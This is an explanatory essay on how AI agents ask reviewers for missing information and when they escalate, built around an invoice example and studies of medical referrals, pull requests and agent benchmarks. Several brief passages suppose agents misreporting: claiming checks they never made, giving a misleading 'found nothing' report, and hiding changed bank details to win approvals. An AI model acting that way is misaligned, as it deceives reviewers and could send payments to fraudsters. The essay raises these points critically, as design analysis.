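The study sorted the analysts' questions by why the information was missing, and this may be more useful to an agent's designer than the program. Analysts asked for some facts, such as the IP address, that the company's own systems could have supplied. They asked for others because the user had left a field blank or because the form had no field for them, as with the manager's approval. An agent with access to the company's records should include any fact it can look up there. If the form lacks a field, however, the agent will probably omit the fact every time until someone changes the form.

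### Referrals that a clinic rejects

Missing information can also end a case without a decision. *Assessing Quality of Referrals to a Community-Based Chronic Pain Clinic* (Mailis, Rafiq and colleagues, 2024) examined 120 referrals that an Ontario clinic had rejected. The clinic rejected 74 (62%) for inadequate information and 46 as inappropriate, for instance because the doctor wanted injections that the clinic doesn't offer. It faxed the doctor the reasons each time.

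Doctors resubmitted 55 of the 120 rejected referrals, and the clinic accepted them, typically after a week but in one case after 96 days. Of the 65 that were never resubmitted, the clinic would probably have accepted 32, more than a quarter of all the rejected referrals, if the doctor had sent the missing information. Counting rounds would make these 32 look efficient, because each involved only one request and one answer. Mailis and colleagues estimate that rejections and resubmissions take 92 to 126 hours of staff time a year, not including calls from distressed patients.

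The clinic had a referral form on its website that listed what to include and which services it didn't provide. Doctors had used it for 31 of the rejected referrals, which were still incomplete or inappropriate. The study can't show whether the form helped, because it covered only rejected referrals, and doctors who used the form may have been rejected less often. The clinic also tried attaching the form to its rejections and sending someone to local practices, but this had very little effect on the rejection rate.

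*Interventions to improve referrals from primary care to outpatient specialist services* (Bolton Saghdaoui, Lampridou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 publications. Templates and referral algorithms (step-by-step rules for whom to refer) improved referrals when clinics combined them with training or other changes. The only study of an algorithm alone found no improvement in referral rates, and neither did a study of a single online seminar. Earlier reviews had found that sending out guidelines alone didn't work. Feedback from colleagues looked more promising, and one earlier review reported that it cut inappropriate referrals by up to half.

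This evidence is weak. About half of the full papers scored below 50% on a quality checklist, and only two of the studies that combined several measures tested them separately. All of the studies measured the rate of referral, which is a poor guide to how many times a referral goes back and forth. It still makes sense that feedback would help, because a doctor who believes a referral is complete has no reason to look for a better template. Bolton Saghdaoui and colleagues cite research in which 69% of family doctors thought they usually included all the relevant information, while only 35% of specialists said they received it.

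An agent's designer can apply this fairly easily. Each time a reviewer has to ask for a fact, the software can record which one, and the designer can change the agent's instructions so that later requests include it. Training a few hundred family doctors is harder because each of them has to change a habit.

### Do agents notice what is missing?

Users and doctors mostly left things out because they didn't know the other side needed them. An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information itself, and then it guesses instead of asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software faults. A language model shortened each fault's description, mostly by removing code and error messages. Agents then tried to fix the faults using the full description, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who had the full text and could answer questions.

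The six models tested rarely asked questions unless instructed to. When they were required to ask, they fixed up to 74% more faults than with the short description alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full text. In a separate test, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones with reasonable accuracy (89% and 84%).

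Some questions were of little use. Llama 3.1 asked which files to change in 30% of cases, although it could have found them in the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked less often, but tended to search the code even after the user had named the files. A reviewer who sees an agent ignore a careful answer is unlikely to write another one.

Newer models are better at asking clarifying questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete brief and questioned a simulated client until it was ready to start. One run of the agent then built the software, while a separate run answered test questions about what the client wanted, so that those questions couldn't give the builder any hints.

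GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 87.5% for its answers about the client's wishes and software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Across the nine models, those that understood the client better also tended to produce more working software (a correlation of 0.89), though stronger models would probably do better at both anyway. The conditions also favored the agents. They were instructed to clarify important details, and a second program checked the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agents saw them, a check that finance departments don't have for their reviewers' replies.

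Li and colleagues also found that, of the missing requirements that eventually came up in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% did so in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports asking questions early and together, before the agent has built anything on a wrong assumption.

Results in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, are less encouraging. Users left some of their requirements unsaid, but on tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the repetition was justified, because certain users had asked to review an action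 first and the agent was seeking confirmation. But a busy reviewer who is asked to repeat an instruction is likely to give a short answer.

Asking about the right thing doesn't guarantee success either. On information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in only 10 of 33 cases. Bad answers were part of the problem. About 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

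Two other projects deal with what makes a question worth asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five essential facts in each task and reveals one only when the agent asks about it specifically, not when it asks for more detail in general. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information most affect success and which questions users can answer, then trains a model on both. An agent with the invoice could ask whether purchasing agreed to the new price. That question is relevant, and the buyer could answer it, but the finance reviewer can't.

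### Questions with a fixed set of answers

An agent can also make its question easier to answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common message format for people and agents working on the same tasks. One message type, the "whisper", is a narrow question that an agent asks during a task. It contains a list of possible answers, a deadline and a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time.

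In one example, an employee asks a company's HR agent about parental leave after an adoption, which the written policy doesn't cover. The agent asks the HR team whether adoption counts the same as a biological birth. The possible answers are "yes-same", "no-different" and "needs-case-by-case", and the last is the default. Someone in HR taps the first option within 30 seconds, and the agent stores the answer for the next employee who asks.

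Fixed answers would have prevented the reply "please check the amount", because the agent wouldn't have offered it. They also let the designer decide in advance what the agent does after each answer. But the right answer may not be on the list. A reviewer in a hurry may then pick the nearest one, and the record will show a clear decision that nobody made. In the HR example, the person who tapped "yes-same" was also answering only one employee's question, but the agent treated the answer as policy for everyone. An agent should reuse an answer only if the person who gave it knew it would be reused.

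The protocol is still a public draft. Shahid and colleagues say it needs pilots and comparative studies, and that structured reviews could overburden people or encourage mechanical approval. The 30-second figure comes from an illustration, so it isn't evidence that whispers save time.

### A complete request for the invoice

Research on medical referrals suggests what a complete request should contain. Osman, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Defining a theoretical framework for a quality referral*, reviewed 54 studies and grouped the findings into four themes: the patient's clinical details, the doctor's reasoning, the patient's own understanding and wishes, and barriers such as lack of time. The elements most relevant to agents are a clear question, the results of earlier investigations and the right level of urgency. Doctors often omit even basic details. In one study, only 22% of referrals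 for chronic sinus trouble included how long the patient had had symptoms. Osman and colleagues turned the framework into a checklist but have tried it on only 20 referrals, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces the number of referrals sent back.

Suppose the invoice is for 40 units. A complete request could look like this:

| Part of the request | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Should we pay €8,600 on this invoice, although the order says €8,000? Payment is due on Friday. |
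| Evidence | The order is for 40 units at €200. The invoice charges for 40 units at €215. The warehouse recorded 40 units. All three documents are attached. |
| Already tried | A second reading of both documents confirmed the figures. A search of the order file found no price change. |
| Not verified | Whether purchasing agreed to €215. The agent cannot read the buyer's email. |
| Option A: pay €8,600 | The agent pays on Friday and records the new price. |
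| Option B: pay €8,000 | The agent pays on Friday and tells the supplier that €600 is in dispute. |
| Option C: pay nothing yet | The agent holds the payment and asks the supplier for a corrected invoice. |
| Option D: cannot decide | The reviewer names the missing fact or the person who can decide, and the agent goes there next. |

A reviewer who reads this has no reason to suspect a misread figure, so they are unlikely to give the answer that started the loop. The unverified part matters most because it shows that the dispute depends on one fact, which purchasing has. A good agent might notice this while filling in the request and ask the buyer first, so that finance receives a question it can settle in one round.

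Stating what each answer leads to helps both the reviewer and the agent. Otherwise, a reviewer might choose option B as a cautious compromise without realising that it starts a dispute with the supplier. The agent also has a next step for every answer. Option D is for reviewers who can't decide, who will otherwise write something vague or choose at random. It asks them for a name or a fact, so they can still move the case forward.

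### When a longer form makes things worse

Longer requests take longer to read, and people fill in forms badly when every field is required. Gupta and colleagues mention users who entered "xx" as a software version just to get past the form. Requiring every field would also stop people who don't have all the details from reporting a problem. Osman and colleagues likewise conclude that a referral letter must balance detail against usability.

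Agents could make the padding worse. A person who doesn't know the version might enter "xx", which the reviewer can easily recognize as a gap. A language model can fill the same field with two fluent sentences that contain no information, and the reviewer has to read them to find out. It may also report checks it never made. The designer can reduce these risks by having the software fill in the "already tried" part from its log of the agent's actions, and by accepting "unknown" as an answer in any field.

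A standard form can also hide what is unusual about a case. Suppose the supplier's bank details have changed since the last invoice, which is a common sign of fraud. The form above has no place for this, so a reviewer who sees eight rows about the price might approve the payment and send €8,600 to a stranger. The request needs a free-text line near the top for anything that differs from the supplier's earlier invoices. The agent should leave it empty when there is nothing to report, because reviewers will learn to skip a line that always contains something.

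Quebec's electronic consultation service handled many requests with a short form. *Improving the Referral Process, Timeliness, Effectiveness, and Equity of Access* (Nabelsi, Lévesque-Chouinard and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot in which family doctors used a deliberately simple form to send specialists a single clinical question, with test results or photographs where relevant. Specialists had seven days to reply and could ask for more information, and the exchange stayed open until the family doctor closed it. Of 1,016 consultations, 63% needed no face-to-face visit, and doctors rated the service highly for its value to them in 98% of cases. The pilot had no comparison group, and the clinics had volunteered, so it can't show that a longer form would have done worse. The specialists were also paid for the time they spent on each question, unlike most finance reviewers.

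A short form works well when follow-up questions are quick and the sender remembers the case. If each round takes a day, the first request should include more. The finance reviewer's workload, used here as a rough test, was 400 minutes a day when each 5-minute round had a 0.5 chance of settling the case. If a fuller request takes 7 minutes to deal with, that chance has to exceed 0.7 for the reviewer to save time. At 0.8, the work falls to 350 minutes a day. Even at 0.7, when the reviewer saves no time, suppliers get an answer sooner because the average case takes 1.4 rounds instead of 2.

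The company can also revise the form as reviewers use it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if their program keeps predicting the same question, the form probably lacks a clear field for it. The company should remove any field that reviewers never use in their decisions, unless it is there to catch something rare and expensive, such as the changed bank details.

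## Answers that send the case back unsettled

Even a complete request can get an answer that the agent can't act on. Suppose the finance reviewer receives the full request about the €8,600 invoice, with the unit prices, the delivery record and the four options. The reviewer could choose an option in a minute, but if the software also offers a free reply box, they may write something else or nothing at all, leaving the agent still unable to settle the invoice.

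| Kind of answer | What the reviewer writes | What the agent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | "Rejected." | What is wrong, and whether a changed request could succeed |
| One objection at a time | "The order number is missing." Two days later: "The VAT is wrong too." | How many more objections will follow |
| Instruction the agent can't carry out | "Look in the buyer's email to see what was agreed." | How to get a fact from a mailbox it can't open |
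| Approval of part of the request | "The 40 units are fine." | Whether to pay €200 or €215 for each |
| Redirection | "This is one for purchasing." | Who in purchasing can decide, and who keeps the case until then |
| Silence | Nothing, and payment is due on Friday | Whether the reviewer refused, forgot or never saw the request |

An objection, a partial approval or a redirection makes progress by narrowing the question, even though it doesn't end the case. A reply of "Rejected" barely narrows it, and although that reply looks final, the supplier has delivered 40 units that somebody still has to pay for. An agent with that task will probably guess what to change and try again.

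Some of these answers are also easy to misread. An agent might take "the 40 units are fine" as permission to pay the full €8,600, although the reviewer had only checked the delivery. If the reviewer tells the agent to look in a mailbox for the buyer's agreement to the new price, and the agent has no access to that mailbox, it should say so and name someone who does. If it searches the order file again instead and reports that it found nothing, the reviewer may conclude that the buyer never agreed.

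### How often hospitals send referrals back

Hospitals give family doctors many of the same answers. Danish hospitals turned away 200,000 referred patients in 2025, about one in seven (The Local, *One in seven patients referred to hospital in Denmark is turned away*, 2026). Before 2018 they accepted nearly all referrals. In New Zealand, rejected referrals rose from about 63,000 in 2018 to 85,000 in 2022 (Betty, *Growth in rejected referrals hitting hard*). The total stayed near 600,000 a year, so the share rejected rose from about 10.5% to 14%. Betty, who chairs an organisation of family doctors, argues that doctors refer only patients with a real need, but we can't confirm that from these figures.

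Healthwatch's *'Referrals black hole'* reports a higher figure for England. Of 1,777 people surveyed in autumn 2022 who had received a referral, 368 (21%) had gone back to their family doctor because the referral had failed. Besides rejections, this figure may include other failures, such as the doctor choosing the wrong service or the patient hearing nothing more. Healthwatch also found that nobody published national figures on where referrals fail.

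A rejection doesn't have to start a loop. Pepping et al. studied 109,953 referrals to 15 Dutch hospital departments between 2019 and 2021. Specialists sent 3.9% of them back to the family doctor with advice on treatment. Of the 3,461 patients whose records covered the next six months, only 274 (7.9%) received another referral for the same problem. At the Ontario pain clinic, doctors resubmitted nearly half of the rejected referrals. The patients and health systems differ, but the contrast is plausible because advice on treatment can end a case, whereas a notice that information is missing gives the doctor a reason to try again. The Dutch figure may also be low because some patients gave up or paid for private care.

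### Two sides of a returned referral

The most detailed account of how these answers affect doctors and patients comes from Southern Denmark, a region of 1.2 million people. For a study published in 2025, researchers interviewed 20 of the region's 36 eligible liaison officers in early 2024. Liaison officers are family doctors whom hospitals employ part-time to improve cooperation with other family doctors. They help colleagues deal with hospital departments and meet regularly with the chief physicians.

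The officers thought cooperation was mostly good, and they objected to only some returns. Well-argued returns gave relevant advice on managing the patient, and some officers reused the plan for later patients. Trust between the doctor, the hospital and the patient suffered when a return was poorly argued. Danish patients can read these letters online, so a letter that calls the referral inadequate may make them doubt their doctor.

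Some departments returned the referral and advised the doctor to try another department, which then returned it too. The officers described patients caught in a loop, although each department could say it had suggested a way forward. They wanted departments to agree on common criteria and to ask for missing information instead of returning the referral.

According to the officers, hospitals more often returned patients with an unclear diagnosis, several illnesses or social problems, because these patients didn't fit the standard pathways. Family doctors sometimes had to send such patients to the emergency department just to get help with a diagnosis. The case then reached the same hospital again, but nobody would count it as a repeated referral. Björkman, Rejler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 studies in *Mapping the literature on improving primary-to-secondary care referrals* and noted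 that structured referral templates can also be too rigid for complex cases. The officers proposed a "red button" for a few high-risk patients whom hospitals could not turn away.

Some officers also said that returns might teach doctors to include irrelevant details because the hospital asked for them, and to leave out relevant facts that would reveal a complex case. An agent could learn the same habits if its designer rewards it for getting requests approved. For example, it might find that reviewers approve invoices faster when it doesn't mention that the supplier's bank details have changed. The designer should therefore judge the agent by whether its payments are correct, not by its approval rate.

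These interviews can't show how often any of this happens. They also give only one side's view, since the officers are family doctors themselves. *Perspektiver på returnerede henvisninger fra sygehusvisitatorer* (Elkjær, Lykkegaard and colleagues, 2025) reports the other side, based on interviews with ten hospital doctors who triage referrals in the same region. All ten came from a group who had offered to share their views, so they may care more about cooperation than most.

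The triage doctors also disliked the system, which they described as one-way communication. It only lets them accept or reject a referral. Once they accept, the hospital must give the patient an appointment date within 72 hours, which leaves little time to ask about a missing test result. Some departments ask the patient directly, while others avoid this for legal reasons or because it blurs who is responsible. Rejecting the referral is often the only practical way to get more time. IT analysts similarly paused the clock by asking users for input the analysts didn't need.

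One triage doctor admitted reading referrals for reasons to reject them, but wished to read them as a doctor who wants to help. Some departments used guidelines as a "shield" to justify returning referrals. Another triage doctor said that family doctors who are at a loss should say so in the referral, because the department wouldn't then refuse it. If so, doctors who hide a patient's complexity may be leaving out the sentence that would get the patient an appointment. They are unlikely to find this out, because the triage doctors rarely discuss rejections with the people who receive them.

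### What a helpful refusal costs

One triage doctor told Elkjær and colleagues that triage can take just 30 seconds, while returning a referral with guidance can take 5 to 10 minutes. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests why short refusals are so common. If a refusal without guidance also takes 30 seconds, and a helpful letter takes the midpoint of 7.5 minutes, the doctor could refuse the same referral 15 times in the time needed to write one letter. Refusing without advice would therefore save the doctor time even if the referral came back several times.

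The repetition takes up other people's time. Another triage doctor traced how an incomplete referral goes from the family doctor to a secretary, then to a specialist who writes a letter about the missing information, then to another secretary and back to the family doctor. If each extra round takes the family doctor 10 minutes, the secretaries 5 minutes between them and the specialist 30 seconds, the total is 15.5 minutes. A helpful letter takes the specialist 7 minutes longer than a short refusal, so it saves time overall if it prevents one extra round in at least about 45% of cases. The specialist still loses time, so a hospital that wants such letters has to allow time for them.

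When an agent sends the request, a helpful answer saves no colleague any work, because the agent can repeat the request in seconds. The finance reviewer may therefore have even less reason to explain a refusal than the Danish specialist does, particularly when the queue is long. But if the reviewer writes that the company never pays a price increase without the buyer's written consent, the agent can apply this to every later invoice, much as the liaison officers reused advice from old letters, and five minutes of writing might prevent dozens of requests.

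The explanation also has to reach the sender. Ali et al. (2025) describe an Ontario hospital where specialists used to write advice on rejected referrals. They weren't paid for this, and family doctors risked overlooking the advice. The hospital introduced two new outcomes, "advice only" and "advice and appointment". In the first year, five specialties used them for 930 of 16,880 referrals. More than 80% of the family doctors who answered a survey found the advice helpful, though only 19% replied. An agent could similarly miss a reviewer's comment if its software passes on only the status "rejected".

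### Asking questions before booking an appointment

San Francisco General Hospital found extra rounds of messages useful for handling referrals. Before it introduced electronic referrals, doctors sent handwritten referrals and faxes, phoned and paged to get an urgent patient seen, which people called "triage by hassle". The new system let the family doctor and the specialist exchange messages through the patient's electronic record. For *Identifying Telemedicine Services to Improve Access to Specialty Care for the Underserved*, Coelho (2011) interviewed 11 doctors who ran clinics in the city's public system, and most were enthusiastic about the new system.

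One family doctor called the system "a conversation starter". Previously, a rheumatologist had to see the patient before the two doctors could discuss the case. Now the specialist could reply that the patient might need a CT scan first. This reply is formally a return, since the referral goes back without a decision, but it names a step that the family doctor can take, and the scan should make the appointment more useful. "Please check the amount" also named a step, but the agent could learn nothing more from it after taking it once.

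One of the doctors said from memory that waiting times fell "from nine months to about two months". The hospital's chief medical officer chose who was interviewed, and the city had brought other hospitals into its programme for uninsured patients, which may also have shortened waits. The case shows how a useful round works, but we can't use it to estimate how much time such rounds save.

The rules for follow-up questions also matter. In the Dutch service described in *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service*, a specialist answers a family doctor's question within five working days, and the doctor can't ask a follow-up. The exchange always ends after one round, but if the specialist misunderstands the question, the doctor has to start a new consultation. The Quebec pilot avoided this by keeping the exchange open until the family doctor closed it, which works only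 if the doctor does so once the question is settled.

England has a similar service, advice and guidance, in which family doctors can consult a specialist before or instead of making a referral. Reliable figures on how many extra rounds it causes or prevents are hard to find. Consultant Connect's *Exclusive pathway data* suggests that one hospital trust could have returned 16% of its ear, nose and throat referrals with a full management plan. The company sells such services, so it has an interest in a high number. At another trust, missing photographs made decisions about skin conditions much less reliable, and a quick request for a picture might have solved the problem.

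Many of the Norwegian consultants interviewed for *The consultants' role in the referring process with general practitioners* said that when a referral left them in doubt, they preferred to see the patient rather than ask the family doctor for more information. This takes an appointment that another patient could have used, but it avoids the loop. The finance reviewer could likewise phone the buyer about the price, which may be quicker than explaining to the agent how to find out.

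### How people answer agents that write code

Software projects offer the best record of how people answer agents. An agent submits a code change as a pull request, and a project maintainer either merges it into the code or closes it. The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests that agents created between January and August 2025. These agents were weaker than those of late 2026, so the findings on their mistakes may be out of date, but the findings on how people reply should stay relevant for longer.

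Many people who reject an agent's pull request don't give a reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covers the discussions of 545 rejected pull requests from five agents and 109 from people. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 600 rejected pull requests from agents, and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 353. The three studies count rejections without a stated reason differently, which changes the result a great deal.

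| Study | Share of agents' rejected pull requests | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 69.0% | No comment or discussion explains the closure |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 38% | No person meaningfully engaged with the pull request |
| Peralta and colleagues | 33.1% | Comments, test results and the way it closed show no reason |

The 69% overstates how often reviewers fail to give an agent an explanation. It includes pull requests that the submitter opened and closed on the same day, which no reviewer needed to answer. Peralta and colleagues report a lower share because they left out pull requests with no human comments. Nakashima and colleagues also found no explanation for 62.4% of the rejected pull requests from people. The sample had only 109 of those, so the difference from 69% could easily be chance.

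Sometimes there is also no independent reviewer. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, some of which are also counted in the 50.2%, the only person involved in the discussion was the author, presumably the one who had set the agent to work. That person may decide without writing down the decision, which saves time but leaves the agent with nothing to learn from.

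Agents seldom abandon a pull request after a person has given feedback. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that in 3.8% of rejected pull requests that had received human feedback, the agent made no further change for more than 14 days. The rate for OpenAI's Codex alone was 10%. Ehsani and colleagues found only nine cases in which agents repeatedly ignored or misunderstood a reviewer's instructions. So when a pull request stalls, it is more likely because the reviewer hasn't responded than because the agent hasn't.

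Useful feedback seems to matter more than a long exchange. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 60 agents' pull requests and found that merging depended on specific feedback and revisions that came closer to what the reviewer wanted, rather than on the number of iterations. In Ehsani and colleagues' larger dataset, neither the number of review comments nor the amount of code changed during review significantly predicted a merge, but each failed automatic test reduced the odds by about 15%. Promising and hopeless changes can both attract many comments, so the number of comments alone is a poor sign of whether a case is moving forward.

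Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, 79.1% went through without visible feedback and revision. In 28 others, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 the reviewer changed the code directly. Those reviewers resemble the Norwegian consultants who preferred to see the patient. Fixing the code directly gets the change merged, but the agent may make the same mistake again.

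Reviewers also write differently to agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 25.92% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.63% on pull requests from people. A colleague may interpret a vague comment or object to it, but an agent is more likely to act on it, so the wording matters more. Ehsani and colleagues quote a good example, in which a reviewer told GitHub's Copilot to fix some conflicts in the code and added "if you cannot fix these then close the PR", which gave the agent an instruction to follow if it failed. For the invoice, the reviewer could write "Ask the buyer. If there is no answer by Thursday, pay €8,000 and dispute the rest."

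Leaving the answers to another AI system doesn't obviously help. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), submitters abandoned 34.88% of the pull requests that only AI programs had reviewed and 21.60% of those that only people had reviewed. The study attributes the difference to noisy comments with little that anyone could act on. This is plausible, but projects may also leave their less important changes to AI reviewers, and people abandon unimportant changes more readily.

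### Stating every objection at once

A company could require reviewers who send a case back to state every objection they know of in the same answer. This would rule out refusals without reasons and stop reviewers from raising known objections one at a time. None of the studies of referrals or pull requests tested such a rule, so its value has to be estimated.

Suppose a full check of an invoice takes 12 minutes, with 3 minutes each for the price, the VAT, the supplier's details and the budget. Each time the reviewer opens the case, they also need 2 minutes to remember what it is about. This invoice has three mistakes, in different parts of the check. A reviewer who stops at each mistake opens the case four times, including the final approval, and spends 12 + 4 × 2 = 20 minutes. A reviewer who completes the check the first time opens the case twice and spends 12 + 2 × 2 = 16 minutes. Both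 totals leave out the time needed to confirm the corrections, which is the same either way.

The rule requires no extra checking here, because the reviewer would have to check all four parts before approving the payment anyway. Checking them all in the first round avoids reopening the case twice. The supplier gains more than the reviewer does, because if each round takes a day, the decision comes after two days instead of four.

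The rule wastes time when one objection is enough to end the case. If a reviewer finds during the price check that the company has already paid the invoice, stopping there takes 5 minutes in total, while finishing the full check takes 14. If all the other invoices have three mistakes each, the rule saves time overall only when fewer than 31% of invoices have a problem that ends the case. The reviewer can avoid most of the waste by looking for these problems first and listing other objections only if there are none.

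Corrections can also cause new objections that nobody could have listed earlier. For instance, the supplier may send a new invoice with the right price but VAT calculated on the old price. The table gives the expected number of rounds for an invoice that starts with three objections, if each correction has a fixed chance of causing one new objection.

| Chance that a correction causes a new objection | Rounds with one objection at a time | Rounds with all known objections at once |
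|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4.1 |

The rule always helps in this model, but when half of all corrections go wrong, a case still takes about four rounds. More thorough reviewing can't fix that. The agent has to check the whole corrected invoice before sending it back, not only the part the reviewer complained about.

A strict version of the rule, in which reviewers lose any objection they didn't raise the first time, would be dangerous. A reviewer who notices only in the second round that the supplier's bank details have changed must still be able to stop the payment. A better rule would let reviewers add objections at any time, with a request to mark each one as new or previously overlooked. If most late objections were overlooked earlier, reviewers probably need a checklist or more time, whereas if most are new, the agent's corrections are introducing problems.

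Reviewers might also protect themselves by listing everything they can think of. The Danish liaison officers complained of "checklist-mania", in which hospitals demanded details that barely helped with triage. An agent that treats every comment as an order could spend days on trivial points and ask the supplier for documents that nobody needs. Reviewers should separate objections that prevent payment from suggestions, and say what would resolve each objection.

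Finally, some objections depend on others, as some of the IT analysts' questions did. The finance reviewer can't check the VAT properly until someone has settled the price. The reviewer can still write "I'll check the VAT once we know the price", which makes it clear to the agent that another round will follow and what it will be about.

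## When the agent should stop trying and hand over

An agent also has to notice at the right time that it needs help. At each step of a task, it can carry on, retry something that failed, finish whatever is still possible, or escalate. If the order database doesn't respond, the agent that pays suppliers should try again a minute later. If the database stays down, the agent can still pay the invoices it has already checked. If an invoice is €600 higher than the order and no record explains why, the agent has to ask someone.

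A premature handoff happens when an agent escalates before making reasonable attempts, for example by asking a reviewer about a database that would have responded a minute later. The opposite mistake is over-persistence, where the agent keeps trying after the evidence shows that only outside help can move the task forward. For example, it might search the order file ten more times for a price agreement that exists only in the buyer's email.

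### A threshold for asking

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) proposes that an agent escalate if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, so the other two conditions probably apply more often.

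DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold for handing over from costs. Suppose an agent chooses which department's budget to charge for each invoice. A wrong choice costs €40 to correct, and asking an accountant takes up €10 of their time. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*) × €40 on average, so asking is cheaper when *p* is below 1 − 10/40, or 75%. In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake).

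The researchers then tested how eight language models make this choice. Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. They estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. Two models escalated so readily that their estimated threshold was above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicts its threshold, so designers have to measure it for each agent.

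When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation. Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 20 percentage points asks only when that chance is actually below 55%.

Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small Qwen model trained on worked calculations chose correctly almost every time when it had the accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without it. The calculation is easy to teach, but it is hard to know how likely the agent is to be right. All eight models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact thresholds are probably out of date.

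### What the threshold leaves out

Suppose the agent may spend up to €5,000 on its own. The disputed invoice for €8,600 exceeds this limit, so under Roitman's rule the agent asks the finance reviewer. Each time the reviewer replies "please check the amount", the agent must escalate again, because the rule does not depend on who answers or how often the agent has already asked. Roitman recommends using separate software to catch repeated actions.

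Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, adds the receiver's chance of being right, *q*. Escalating costs the effort of asking plus the expected cost of a wrong answer from the receiver. Continuing costs the agent's remaining work plus the expected cost of its own mistake. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

*q* − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake) + (cost of the remaining work / cost of a mistake).

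In the budget example, the remaining work is negligible, so the threshold is *q* − 0.25. If the accountant is experienced and right 95% of the time, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 70% sure. If the accountant is new and right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 35%. An agent that is 50% sure should therefore ask the experienced accountant, but decide for itself if only the new one is available.

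Both formulas assume that one escalation settles the question. Shaikh's agent hands its task to a larger model and never gets it back. To allow for repeated escalations, suppose the accountant is always right in the end, but each round settles the question only with probability *c*. Settling it then takes 1/*c* rounds on average, as before, so asking costs €10/*c*.

| Chance that a round settles the question (*c*) | Average cost of asking | The agent should ask if its chance of being right is below |
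|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | 75% |
| 0.8 | €12.50 | 69% |
| 0.5 | €20 | 50% |
| 0.25 | €40 | 0% (never ask) |

At *c* = 0.25, asking is as bad as a guaranteed mistake. If the accountant has already returned the same question without an answer, *c* is even lower. The agent could then choose a budget itself, since mistakes are easy to correct. It can't settle the €8,600 invoice itself, because it has no authority to pay, so it has to ask a different question or ask someone else, such as the buyer.

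The simple threshold also ignores what the agent could learn before deciding. Suppose the agent is 60% sure which budget to charge, and searching last year's invoices costs €1. Half of the time the search makes it 95% sure, and half of the time it leaves it only 25% sure. On average the agent is as sure as before, but its decision improves. Asking at once costs €10, while acting when 95% sure has an expected cost of €2. If the agent searches first, acts when it is 95% sure and asks otherwise, the expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = €7. Shaikh makes the same point with an analogy to share options, which have value even if nobody expects the share price to rise.

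### Carrying on after the evidence is in

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, the most detailed test of whether agents stop at the right time. The benchmark is built from 102 software repair tasks. The tasks are solvable, but the researchers put one of twelve blockers in the agent's way. Most of the blockers involve files or the sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent runs its commands.

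| Kind of blocker | The twelve conditions | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent may not change; missing software package; sandbox lost early | Check for a permitted way to recover, then report what help it needs |
| Limit on testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the repair and state what it couldn't verify |
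| Temporary fault | One failed call to Git, a version control tool; two failed calls to the sandbox | Retry and carry on |
| Task mismatch | The reported fault is already gone | Check this and report it |

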